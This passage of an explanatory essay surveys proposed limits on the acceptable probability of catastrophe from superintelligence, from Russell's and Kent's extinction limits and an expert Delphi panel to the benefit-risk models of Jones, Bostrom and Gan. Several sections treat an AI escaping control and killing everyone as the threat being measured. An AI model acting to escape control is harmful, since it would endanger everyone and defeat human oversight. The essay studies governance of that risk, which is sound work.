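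Russell also uses his limit to measure how far AI falls short, and those figures have changed too. He told Whitworth that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Two months later, according to Mint, he said the factor was 10 million to 50 million. The larger factor seems to come from comparing company leaders' estimates of 10 per cent or more directly with a limit for a single year. Those estimates are of total risk, usually with no stated period. A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over 25 years is about 1.1 per cent a year, which is about a million times the looser limit. This correction makes the gap much smaller but hardly affects the argument.

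In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, he asked for a barrier that developers could cross only by demonstrating the required safety properties, as aircraft makers must. He had earlier told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, as engineers do.

### A radiation limit scaled up to everyone

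Kent wrote his paper after a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that the Moon and the stars have survived natural collisions. One group's main bound was two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, which it called "safe and stringent".

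A risk of two in 100 million is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year, but Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would put the tolerable number at about ten or fewer. The same group had claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But that is 50 million runs of ten years, and at a risk of two in 100 million per run, the cumulative chance of destroying the Earth is 63 per cent.

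He then looked for a limit that a public body had already adopted. Britain's radiation protection board required the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing risks to the most exposed people until they fell below one in a million a year. Kent took an event of the kind these rules cover to kill about five people. The permitted number of expected deaths is therefore five in a million a year. If a catastrophe that kills everyone is to cause no more expected deaths than that, its yearly probability can be at most

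$$p = \frac{10^{-6} \times 5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15}.$$

That is one in a million billion a year, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-18}$ a day. Kent thinks the real limit should be far lower. He makes the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, which would make killing everyone at once at least as bad as killing the same number of people separately, and probably worse.

Counting future generations lowers the limit further. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. About $10^{17}$ lives would then be lost, ten million times the number of people alive, so the limit falls to $10^{-22}$ a year. Kent presents this as a crude calculation and concedes that it raises hard questions, such as who bears the loss when people are never born.

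Critics told him that such limits were impossibly utopian and would stop many human activities besides collider experiments. He answered that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of trial runs could have greatly reduced the bounds on the collider's risk. His answer seems fair for a collider, because established physics gives strong reasons to expect no disaster. We have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence will do, so a developer has nothing that could support a figure of $10^{-15}$.

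Kent also describes a limit that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project, apparently set for himself. Before the first bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. A one-off risk of three in a million equals the risk accumulated over 300 years at Russell's looser limit.

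### Ten per cent in five years

A much higher limit comes from an expert panel at MIT and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The 272 experts each rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

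The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, all 24 risks were still at 5 per cent or more, and five stayed above 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher who supervised the study, told the University of Queensland (2026) that the nuclear and aviation industries would also consider it intolerable.

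A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years is about 5.8 in 100,000 a day, or one in 17,000. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 88 per cent, so 10 per cent would be an odd limit to adopt. Saeri and colleagues do not recommend it as one. In a footnote, they call it a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, "not an objective threshold". It serves as a warning level, and nobody on the project suggests that 9 per cent would be acceptable.

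In these estimates, a catastrophe could be far less severe than extinction, such as a wave of fraud that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They chose their own areas of expertise, and people who study a danger may well rate it higher than others would. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they counted only events that kill hundreds of millions of people. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 figures into the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because a single chain of events could set off several.

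### Why two limits can differ a millionfold

| Line | Harm | As stated | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intolerable" | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 10% over five years | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Russell, looser end | Extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Russell, stricter end | Extinction | 1 in a billion a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Radiation limit scaled to everyone alive | Extinction | $10^{-15}$ a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-18}$ |
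| The same with future generations | Extinction | $10^{-22}$ a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-25}$ |

The "intolerable" line is about two million times higher than Russell's looser limit, mostly because of the size of the harm. Extinction would kill about 8,200 times as many people as the panel's minimum of one million, so scaling in proportion to deaths lowers the line from 5.8 in 100,000 to about seven in a billion. The remaining factor of about 260 is the gap between a risk no regulator would tolerate and one people would accept, which is also why Britain's two nuclear lines are a hundred times apart.

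Russell's looser limit is ten million times higher than the scaled-up radiation limit. Russell makes the meltdown limit ten to a hundred times stricter to cover extinction, while Kent divides the limit by the number of people at risk. Neither rule is a law of risk analysis. Most people would agree that the limit should fall as the harm grows, but the choice of how steeply it should fall can change the answer by a factor of millions.

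Regulators disagree widely even about the same harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, which range from one in a million a year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion a year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, those figures give a limit for extinction between about $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-18}$ a year. Kent's figure is inside that range. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is about 80,000 times more permissive than the most lenient end, so people who find it absurdly strict are objecting to a figure that is mild by the standards of ordinary safety rules.

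The size of a limit also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to apply three limits to each rocket launch, of 30 in a million each, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the total danger allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. A daily limit for a superintelligence could be misread in the same way unless it is clear whether it covers one copy or all of them, and one route to disaster or every route.

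### Objections to borrowing a limit

Koessler and colleagues regard the scarcity of data on past failures as the main argument against relying on numerical limits for AI. Nobody understands well how the systems work or why they fail, and experts are poor at estimating rare events. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate when a high one would stop a launch. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. They also suggest splitting a scenario into stages and asking different people to estimate each, so that no single person could control the total estimate. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider only how much a model helps with acquiring the agent, and another only how much it helps with releasing it.

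Aviation engineers also calculate the rates of failures that have never happened, using the known failure rates of parts. AI developers can't copy that method yet, because a neural network has no list of parts with known failure rates. But a limit can still be useful when the estimates are bad. If the best guess at a system's risk is 1 per cent a year and the limit is one in 100 million, the system would fail the test even if the guess were 1,000 times too high. The precision of the estimate matters only when a system seems to be close to the limit.

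Another objection is that established industries set their limits when they already knew what benefits to expect. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators choose an acceptable level of risk by copying other industries, weighing costs and benefits, or looking at the risks people already take, such as driving. Copying seems to be the most common method, which may be why so many regulators have the same limit, a one-in-a-million chance per year of an individual's death. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its rival for generating electricity. A superintelligence has no such rival, and if it could end most disease, a limit designed for power stations might be far too strict.

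Kent faced the same complaint about his collider figures. He replied that benefits can make a risk worth taking but can't make it negligible, and the collider's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible. The distinction applies well to AI. A borrowed limit gives a level below which a risk hardly needs a justification. Above it, someone has to show that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk, which takes a different kind of calculation.

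The hardest objection is about the difference between a risk to each person and a risk to everyone together. Suppose a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in any given year. Even for healthy young adults in rich countries, this would raise the yearly chance of death only from about 700 in a million to 701. Regulators in many industries accept a one-in-a-million risk to an individual. If safety matters only because each person's life does, it is hard to see why the same risk should become unacceptable when everyone would die together.

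The usual reply is that regulators do treat the two differently. Koessler and colleagues explain that many set an "individual" limit on the chance that a particular person dies and a separate "societal" limit on the chance of a single event that kills many. American nuclear rules, for example, apply the individual limit to people within a mile of a plant and the societal limit to everyone within fifty miles. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction means 8,200 expected deaths a year, but everyone would die in the same event. Nobody would be left to mourn, investigate or rebuild, and there would be no later generations. How much those further losses matter is a question of values, and someone who gives them no weight can reasonably prefer a much looser limit than Kent's.

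### Using risk limits to set capability limits

For real AI systems, Koessler and colleagues recommend a more modest approach than a strict numerical test. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Their example of a risk threshold is a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold might be the ability to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Testers can check an ability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

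They advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable. A company should then work out, step by step, how a model might cause harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the company's main basis for deciding whether to train or release a model. The risk estimate informs the decision but doesn't settle it. For example, if the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. As estimates improve, companies could give them more weight.

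Koessler and colleagues want the limit set before the risk is estimated, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to decide that its risk is acceptable. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, since the danger falls on the public. They propose that it cover about twelve months, to fit the business year, and apply worldwide, because companies sell their systems worldwide. A yearly limit would suit a superintelligence reasonably well, provided that its owners review the figure when they upgrade the system.

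### How developers came to measure marginal risk

In practice, developers have mostly considered marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk without it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. In 2024 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and others applied the idea of marginal risk to open models, which anyone can download, and argued that critics should show what such models add to the information already online. Companies then began to compare themselves with one another. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

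Marginal risk is attractive partly because it looks easier to measure. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task. Koessler and colleagues support using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

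They also see a problem with it, because nobody has settled what the baseline should be. If the baseline includes rival companies' systems, each company can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others' recklessness. Suppose each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the existing yearly risk. After twenty releases, the yearly risk could have risen by two percentage points even though every company kept to its limit.

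The failure that most worries people about a superintelligence is that it escapes control and kills everyone. Koessler and colleagues regard this as a new risk created by AI. Without AI the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. Comparing against a baseline makes a developer's system look less risky only if rivals are building similar systems, and that is a bad reason to accept more danger.

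The same confusion can affect predictions. When Slattery (2026) announced the expert panel's results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not only AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, experts might be attributing dangers to AI that would exist anyway.

### Numbers in law and company rules

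At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". They could define those thresholds by estimates of risk, by model capabilities or in other ways. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then all used capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept, with the possible exception of Google, which had made a vague commitment to proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks.

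The best-known AI laws contain numbers, but none for the probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under the Act, safety measures are meant to reflect the severity and probability of each risk, but there is no maximum for either. The EU's 2025 code of practice for such models asks companies to define tiers of risk by capability and makes risk estimates optional. California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A court could read "foreseeable and material" as 10 per cent or as one in 10,000.

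The main company frameworks published by the end of 2025 had no ceiling on the chance of catastrophe either, though developers revise these documents often. The closest thing to one was in the August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. That limits how often a model misbehaves when testers provoke it, but the framework did not include the separate argument needed to get from there to a chance of anyone being killed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) still had sections on open problems in setting risk criteria and in deciding which risks to accept.

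## Limits worked out by weighing benefits against risk

Limits taken from aviation or nuclear power don't account for the benefits a superintelligence might bring. One way to include them is to put a value on each possible outcome and calculate the chance of failure at which running the system stops being worthwhile. Economists and philosophers have done this for AI, and their answers range from zero to any risk short of certain extinction. Much of the difference comes from whose lives they count and whether they allow for waiting until the system is safer. Failure again means the death of everyone, except where a paper defines it differently.

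### A single gamble

Suppose you can switch the system on only once, and it then either goes well for good or fails immediately. Call the value of the good outcome $G$, the value of carrying on without the system $S$, and the value of failure $F$. If the chance of failure is $p$, switching on is worth $(1-p)G + pF$ on average. That equals $S$ at the break-even probability,

$$p^* = \frac{G-S}{G-F}.$$

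The numerator is what people stand to gain, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. Let life as it is now be worth 1 and extinction 0. If success would make life twice as good, $G$ is 2 and the break-even probability is 50 per cent. If success would make life only a tenth better, $G$ is 1.1 and the break-even probability is about 9 per cent.

The formula also works in reverse, showing what a person would have to believe to hold a given limit. Somebody who would accept a risk of at most 2 per cent might think that success would improve life by only about 2 per cent, or that success would double the value of life but extinction would be 48 times as bad as present life is good. Few people would recognise either as their own reasoning, so most stated limits probably don't come from a calculation like this.

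### A limit per day

A system that runs for years needs a limit on its hazard rate. Suppose a year of ordinary life is worth $u_0$ and the background risk is a constant yearly chance $m_0$ that everything ends. The average wait for the end is $1/m_0$ years, so the future without the system is worth $u_0/m_0$. With the system, each year is worth $u_1$, and the background risk changes to $m_1$, since a superintelligence might prevent a war or a pandemic. The system also adds a hazard of its own, $h$, which makes that future worth $u_1/(m_1+h)$. Running it is worthwhile as long as the second future is worth at least as much as the first, which means

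$$h \le m_0\frac{u_1}{u_0} - m_1.$$

If the system would make life twice as good and cut the background risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, the largest acceptable hazard would be $0.1\% \times 2 - 0.05\%$, or 0.15 per cent a year, which is about 4 in a million a day. These inputs are made up, so the result is only an illustration. That limit would allow a 14 per cent chance of extinction over a century, and it is 150,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year.

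If there were no background risk, the limit would fall to zero. A world with no other dangers would last forever, while any constant hazard would eventually end it, and doubling the quality of life can't make up for the loss of infinitely many years. The limit therefore depends heavily on the background risk, which nobody knows well. This dependence also gives anyone who wants to run a dangerous system a motive to exaggerate every other danger.

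Two common assumptions loosen the limit a great deal. One is discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. A discount rate $\rho$ acts like an extra yearly chance that the future ends, with or without the system, so it adds to both $m_0$ and $m_1$. The other is counting only people alive now. Their background risk includes dying of old age, which is far more likely in any year than extinction.

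| Assumptions | Largest added risk per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk falls from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, life twice as good | 0.15% | 4 in a million |
| The same, discounting the future at 1% a year | 1.15% | 31 in a million |
| No background risk, no discounting, life twice as good | 0 | 0 |
| Only people alive now, 40 years of life left without the system and 1,400 with it, life no better | 2.4% | 66 in a million |

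The lifespans in the last row are Bostrom's. All four rows assume a steady hazard, as Ana did. Ben thought the system was probably safe for ever but had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. The single gamble fits his view better, so he should compare his 5 per cent with the break-even probability.

### Growth against extinction

Jones made a similar comparison between economic growth and extinction. In his first model, an AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He values a forty-year-old's remaining forty years in the United States at $10 million, or about $250,000 a year. That yearly value is about six times the $40,000 or so that an average person consumes in a year.

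At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, running the AI for one more year brings 10 per cent growth, at a risk equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. At 2 per cent a year, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, which outweighs the growth, so the AI should never run. The break-even hazard is one sixth of 10 per cent, or 1.67 per cent a year, which is about one in 22,000 a day.

Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, people would not run the AI for ever. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, until the growth is no longer worth the risk. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money comes to matter less. Under what economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for forty years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings the one in three chance of extinction described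 earlier. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If each doubling adds only a quarter as much, they should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 per cent. The assumption about how people value money changes the amount of risk worth taking by a factor of more than ten, even though the AI is the same.

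In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk that would still be worth taking.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
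|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, well-being has a ceiling. People are already fairly close to it, and infinite wealth only takes them up to it, so they should accept barely more risk for infinite wealth than for fast growth. Longer life is different because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life, so someone can sensibly risk their remaining years for a chance at twice as many.

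Jones counts future generations by lowering the discount rate, which can lower or raise the cutoffs depending on what the AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the cutoffs in the lower two rows fall from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent. They approach zero as the discount rate does, because an endless future is at stake. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise to about 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones gives a simple case in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives a fixed span. Doubling the span doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to get it. This is the break-even formula with values of 2, 1 and 0.

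The 91 per cent figure assumes that people who turn down the AI keep today's death rate for ever. Ordinary medicine would presumably halve that rate eventually, so refusing the AI would only delay the longer lives, and a delay of a century or two is a small loss in a very long future. A safer AI might also be developed in the meantime. Jones notes at the end of his paper that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. After he corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice in some cases that the original version had missed.

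Jones points out another simplification in his calculation, which treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Anyone who thinks the first is worse would want lower cutoffs.

### Counting only the people alive now

In his paper on timing, Bostrom also gets very high cutoffs by measuring everything in years of life for people who already exist. With his averages of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the break-even formula gives $(1400-40)/1400$, or 97.1 per cent. If life also became ten times as good, the cutoff would be 99.7 per cent. If success added only twenty years, the cutoff would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

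These results assume that an extra year of life is worth the same to everyone, however many years they already have. Bostrom doubts that most people feel this way. He points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, a bet that exactly breaks even under the formula. Discounting future years matters more. At 3 per cent a year, centuries of extra life count for very little, and the 97 per cent cutoff falls to about 44 per cent.

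The 97 per cent figure also compares launching today with never launching, which is rarely the real choice. If safety research is making progress, people can launch later at a lower risk. Suppose it reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate $r$. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

$$x^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1 u_0/u_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

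Under Bostrom's assumptions, if a system starts at a 20 per cent risk and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year, the best plan is to wait 8.1 months, until the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, the best plan is to launch straight away, and at 50 per cent it is to wait 9.4 years.

The formula also works for humanity as a whole if the background risk is the yearly chance of extinction instead of one person's death. The right-hand column below uses the same made-up values as the daily limit (a yearly extinction risk that falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, and life that becomes twice as good).

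| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Highest risk worth launching at, people alive now | Highest risk worth launching at, humanity's whole future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 75% |
| 1% | 69% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

If safety research makes no progress, counting future generations changes the limit only modestly. With progress of 10 per cent a year, counting them makes the limit about 26 times stricter, because humanity as a whole has time to wait and people now alive don't. The option to wait can affect the limit more than the choice of whose lives to count. The 97 per cent figure is an acceptable risk only on the assumption that safety research will achieve nothing.

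Bostrom acknowledges that his calculation leaves out future people, and he mentions his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if they are counted. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström argues that this disclaimer is not enough, because researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first and policymakers might take the calculation literally. He also doubts that it describes what existing people want. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Many of them care what happens after their own deaths, which a total of their own life-years leaves out.

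Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a powerful system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system. He also models safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, with developers launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. He warns that a pause can go wrong, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

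### What a strict limit would cost

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan instead takes as given a limit on the risk of failure, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, and works out what would have to be given up to keep it. The example figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan stresses that they are judgments, not measurements. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. The proposed rule caps the hazard for the whole industry at 4.9 per cent a month. It also limits the delay to twelve months, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

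A cap of 4.9 per cent a month is about one in 620 a day, far above any other limit in this field. If the hazard stayed at the cap for the full 30 months, the total risk would be 77 per cent, no better than going at full speed. In practice the hazard would be well below the cap for most of that time. Gan proposes that developers spend the first year using all their computing power on safety research. Computing power quadruples in a year. Developers could then carry out the original 18 months of development with an eighth of their computers instead of half, and keep the rest on safety.

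The total risk under this plan is 2 per cent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and 8 per cent if it is about 30 per cent less productive. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. A plan with a shorter pause would reduce that loss to 4.1 per cent but leave an 8 per cent risk.

Gan doesn't convert risk into money or life-years, so counting future generations would not change any of these numbers. It might change which plan a person prefers, but even someone who counts only their own life should probably choose the safer one. They would give up about five months' worth of extra AI services. If losing control meant death, they would avoid a 6 per cent chance of losing perhaps 40 years of life, an average gain of 2.4 years.

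Waiting helps only if the research works. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. If it achieved nothing, slowing down could make things worse, because people would live alongside dangerous systems for longer. One rule that Gan tests, a limit on how much computing power goes into making models stronger, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

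### Yudkowsky's bar

People who expect disaster can still accept surprisingly high risks. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one "pivotal act" if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal act is something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

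He expects that otherwise, about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and eventually one of them will do it. On that view the status quo is worth almost nothing. With $S$ and $F$ both near zero, the break-even probability is close to 100 per cent, so a bar of 50 per cent is stricter than the formula requires.

He also thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in building a system that isn't certain to kill everyone. A team that managed that could, he writes, probably get the chance below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. The 50 per cent figure reflects how far he thinks developers are from any acceptable system, and he would not expect a capable team to stop there. Because the figure depends on his pessimism, someone who thinks today's methods would mostly work can't adopt it on the same grounds.

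Yudkowsky and Soares later said that they do not demand proof of safety and approve of justified risks, which fits the 2022 bar well. But the alternative to taking the risk has changed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that an agreement among the big developers would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. His book with Soares calls for a global ban covering advanced AI, the computers that support it and research into better algorithms, which is roughly that exception. If such a ban held, the status quo would no longer be hopeless, and the break-even formula would require a risk much lower than 50 per cent.

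The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets a stricter limit for similar reasons. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that Aaronson calls the largest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 per cent. Aaronson also argues that many other things could wipe us out and that AI might save us from them. But he does not think those dangers make extinction nearly certain, so he thinks we have much more to lose by building AI. Häggström gives no exact limit of his own, saying only that it is far above $10^{-30}$ and far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10 per cent.

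### Repeated bets and ruin

A gambler who always takes bets that are good on average can still lose everything. Suppose a coin lands in your favour 60 per cent of the time, and each day you can bet any part of your savings at even odds. Betting all of it every day gives the highest average result, about six times your savings after ten days. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent chance that you win all ten bets, and otherwise you end up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making savings grow as fast as possible in the long run, you would bet a fifth of your savings each day.

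The argument against AI is that people should not bet everything on a technology that could kill everyone, even at good odds. Ten such bets, each with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, leave a 35 per cent chance of survival. Häggström makes the same point about Aaronson's 2 per cent limit. If a company may take that risk with one new model, the next model and every rival's model would presumably be allowed the same risk, and after 35 releases extinction would be more likely than not.

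One reply is that the formula for the hazard rate already allows for repetition, since it includes how long the future is expected to last. Another is that refusing to build the system is also a repeated bet when there is any background risk, because each year without it brings another small chance of extinction. Both replies are fair, but a limit on the risk from each model released still does little without a limit on the whole series of releases.

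Applied literally, the Kelly rule also forbids any chance of total ruin, however small, because it maximises the average logarithm of the gambler's money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street has more than a $10^{-30}$ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. If he is right, the rule would forbid that too. Jones also uses logarithms but gets a limit of one in three, because he gives death a value of zero rather than minus infinity. Using a logarithm therefore does little by itself to determine the limit, and most of the disagreement is about how bad failure would be.

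A gambler can bet only a fifth of their savings, but it is unclear whether anyone could limit the stakes in a similar way with a superintelligence. Early, weaker systems allow something like this because they can't yet do much damage. But if a single copy could escape and kill everyone, running one copy in one laboratory puts as many lives at risk as releasing it to the world.

### Gambling with other people's lives

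The limits these formulas give do not depend on whether the people at risk consent to the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the car over an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone inside. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström notes that the driver at least asks, while AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

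Informed consent, the obvious remedy, is hard to extend from medicine to large projects. Häggström takes the problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would block every project that affects many people, and would have prevented much of the technological progress that made us richer, but anyone without a veto hasn't consented. Häggström concludes that the decision needs the collective agreement of a well-informed public, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue. He later went further, calling for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

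In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker answers that people constantly put others at risk without asking. Drivers may run somebody over, and anyone who has a conversation may pass on the flu. If those acts are permissible, imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, and the argument has to be about the size of the risk. That seems right but incomplete. Most people whom traffic puts at risk also benefit from it, and they can vote for speed limits and sue a reckless driver. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so people would have to agree to the risk beforehand.

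Waiting also imposes a risk on people without their consent. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, and some would live if a friendly superintelligence arrived in time. He notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. If each person faces a constant chance of death and safety work cuts the risk of a launch by 10 per cent a year, the formula for $x^*$ gives very different limits for different people. Acting in their own interest, someone with a life expectancy of five years should want a launch once the risk falls to 65 per cent, while someone with a life expectancy of sixty years should hold out for 13 per cent. A majority vote would let one group impose its preference on the other, though most people would prefer that to letting a company decide.

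### When the stakes are vast

Expected value is hard to trust when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. Häggström takes seriously the 8,000 or so expected deaths implied by a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but he does not treat that figure as decisive. One of Bostrom's estimates is that $10^{16}$ people might one day live on Earth, and including them in the loss raises the figure to ten billion. Under his larger estimates, which include people spread across other galaxies, even a chance of $10^{-30}$ can mean trillions of expected deaths. No society could run on that basis, because every ordinary act would look like a crime. The difficulty resembles Pascal's Wager, in which the promise of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh any doubt that it exists.

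Häggström now considers future generations a distraction in arguments about AI risk, because the death of everyone alive is reason enough to be careful. Leaving out future generations avoids the problem of vast numbers in practice, but such numbers can also appear on the benefit side. In Jones's model with log utility, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

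The break-even formula gives some protection against very large values because it depends only on their relative sizes. If $G$ and $S$ both become a trillion times larger while extinction stays at zero, the answer is unchanged. But the answer is distorted if people in the distant future are counted on only one side. A calculation that includes every future person whom extinction would prevent from existing, but only the next few decades of benefit from the system, will rule out almost any risk. If it instead includes a thousand extra years of life for everybody now alive, but nobody born later, it will allow almost any risk.

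Putting a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be also stops vast numbers from dominating the calculation, but the choice of ceiling then largely decides the answer. With infinite wealth on offer and no change in the death rate, Jones's cutoff is 93 per cent when well-being has almost no ceiling and 2.6 per cent when people are already close to it. Economists have evidence about how people value ordinary changes in income but not infinite wealth, so they can't use it to determine which ceiling is right.

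## Why people find it hard to name a number

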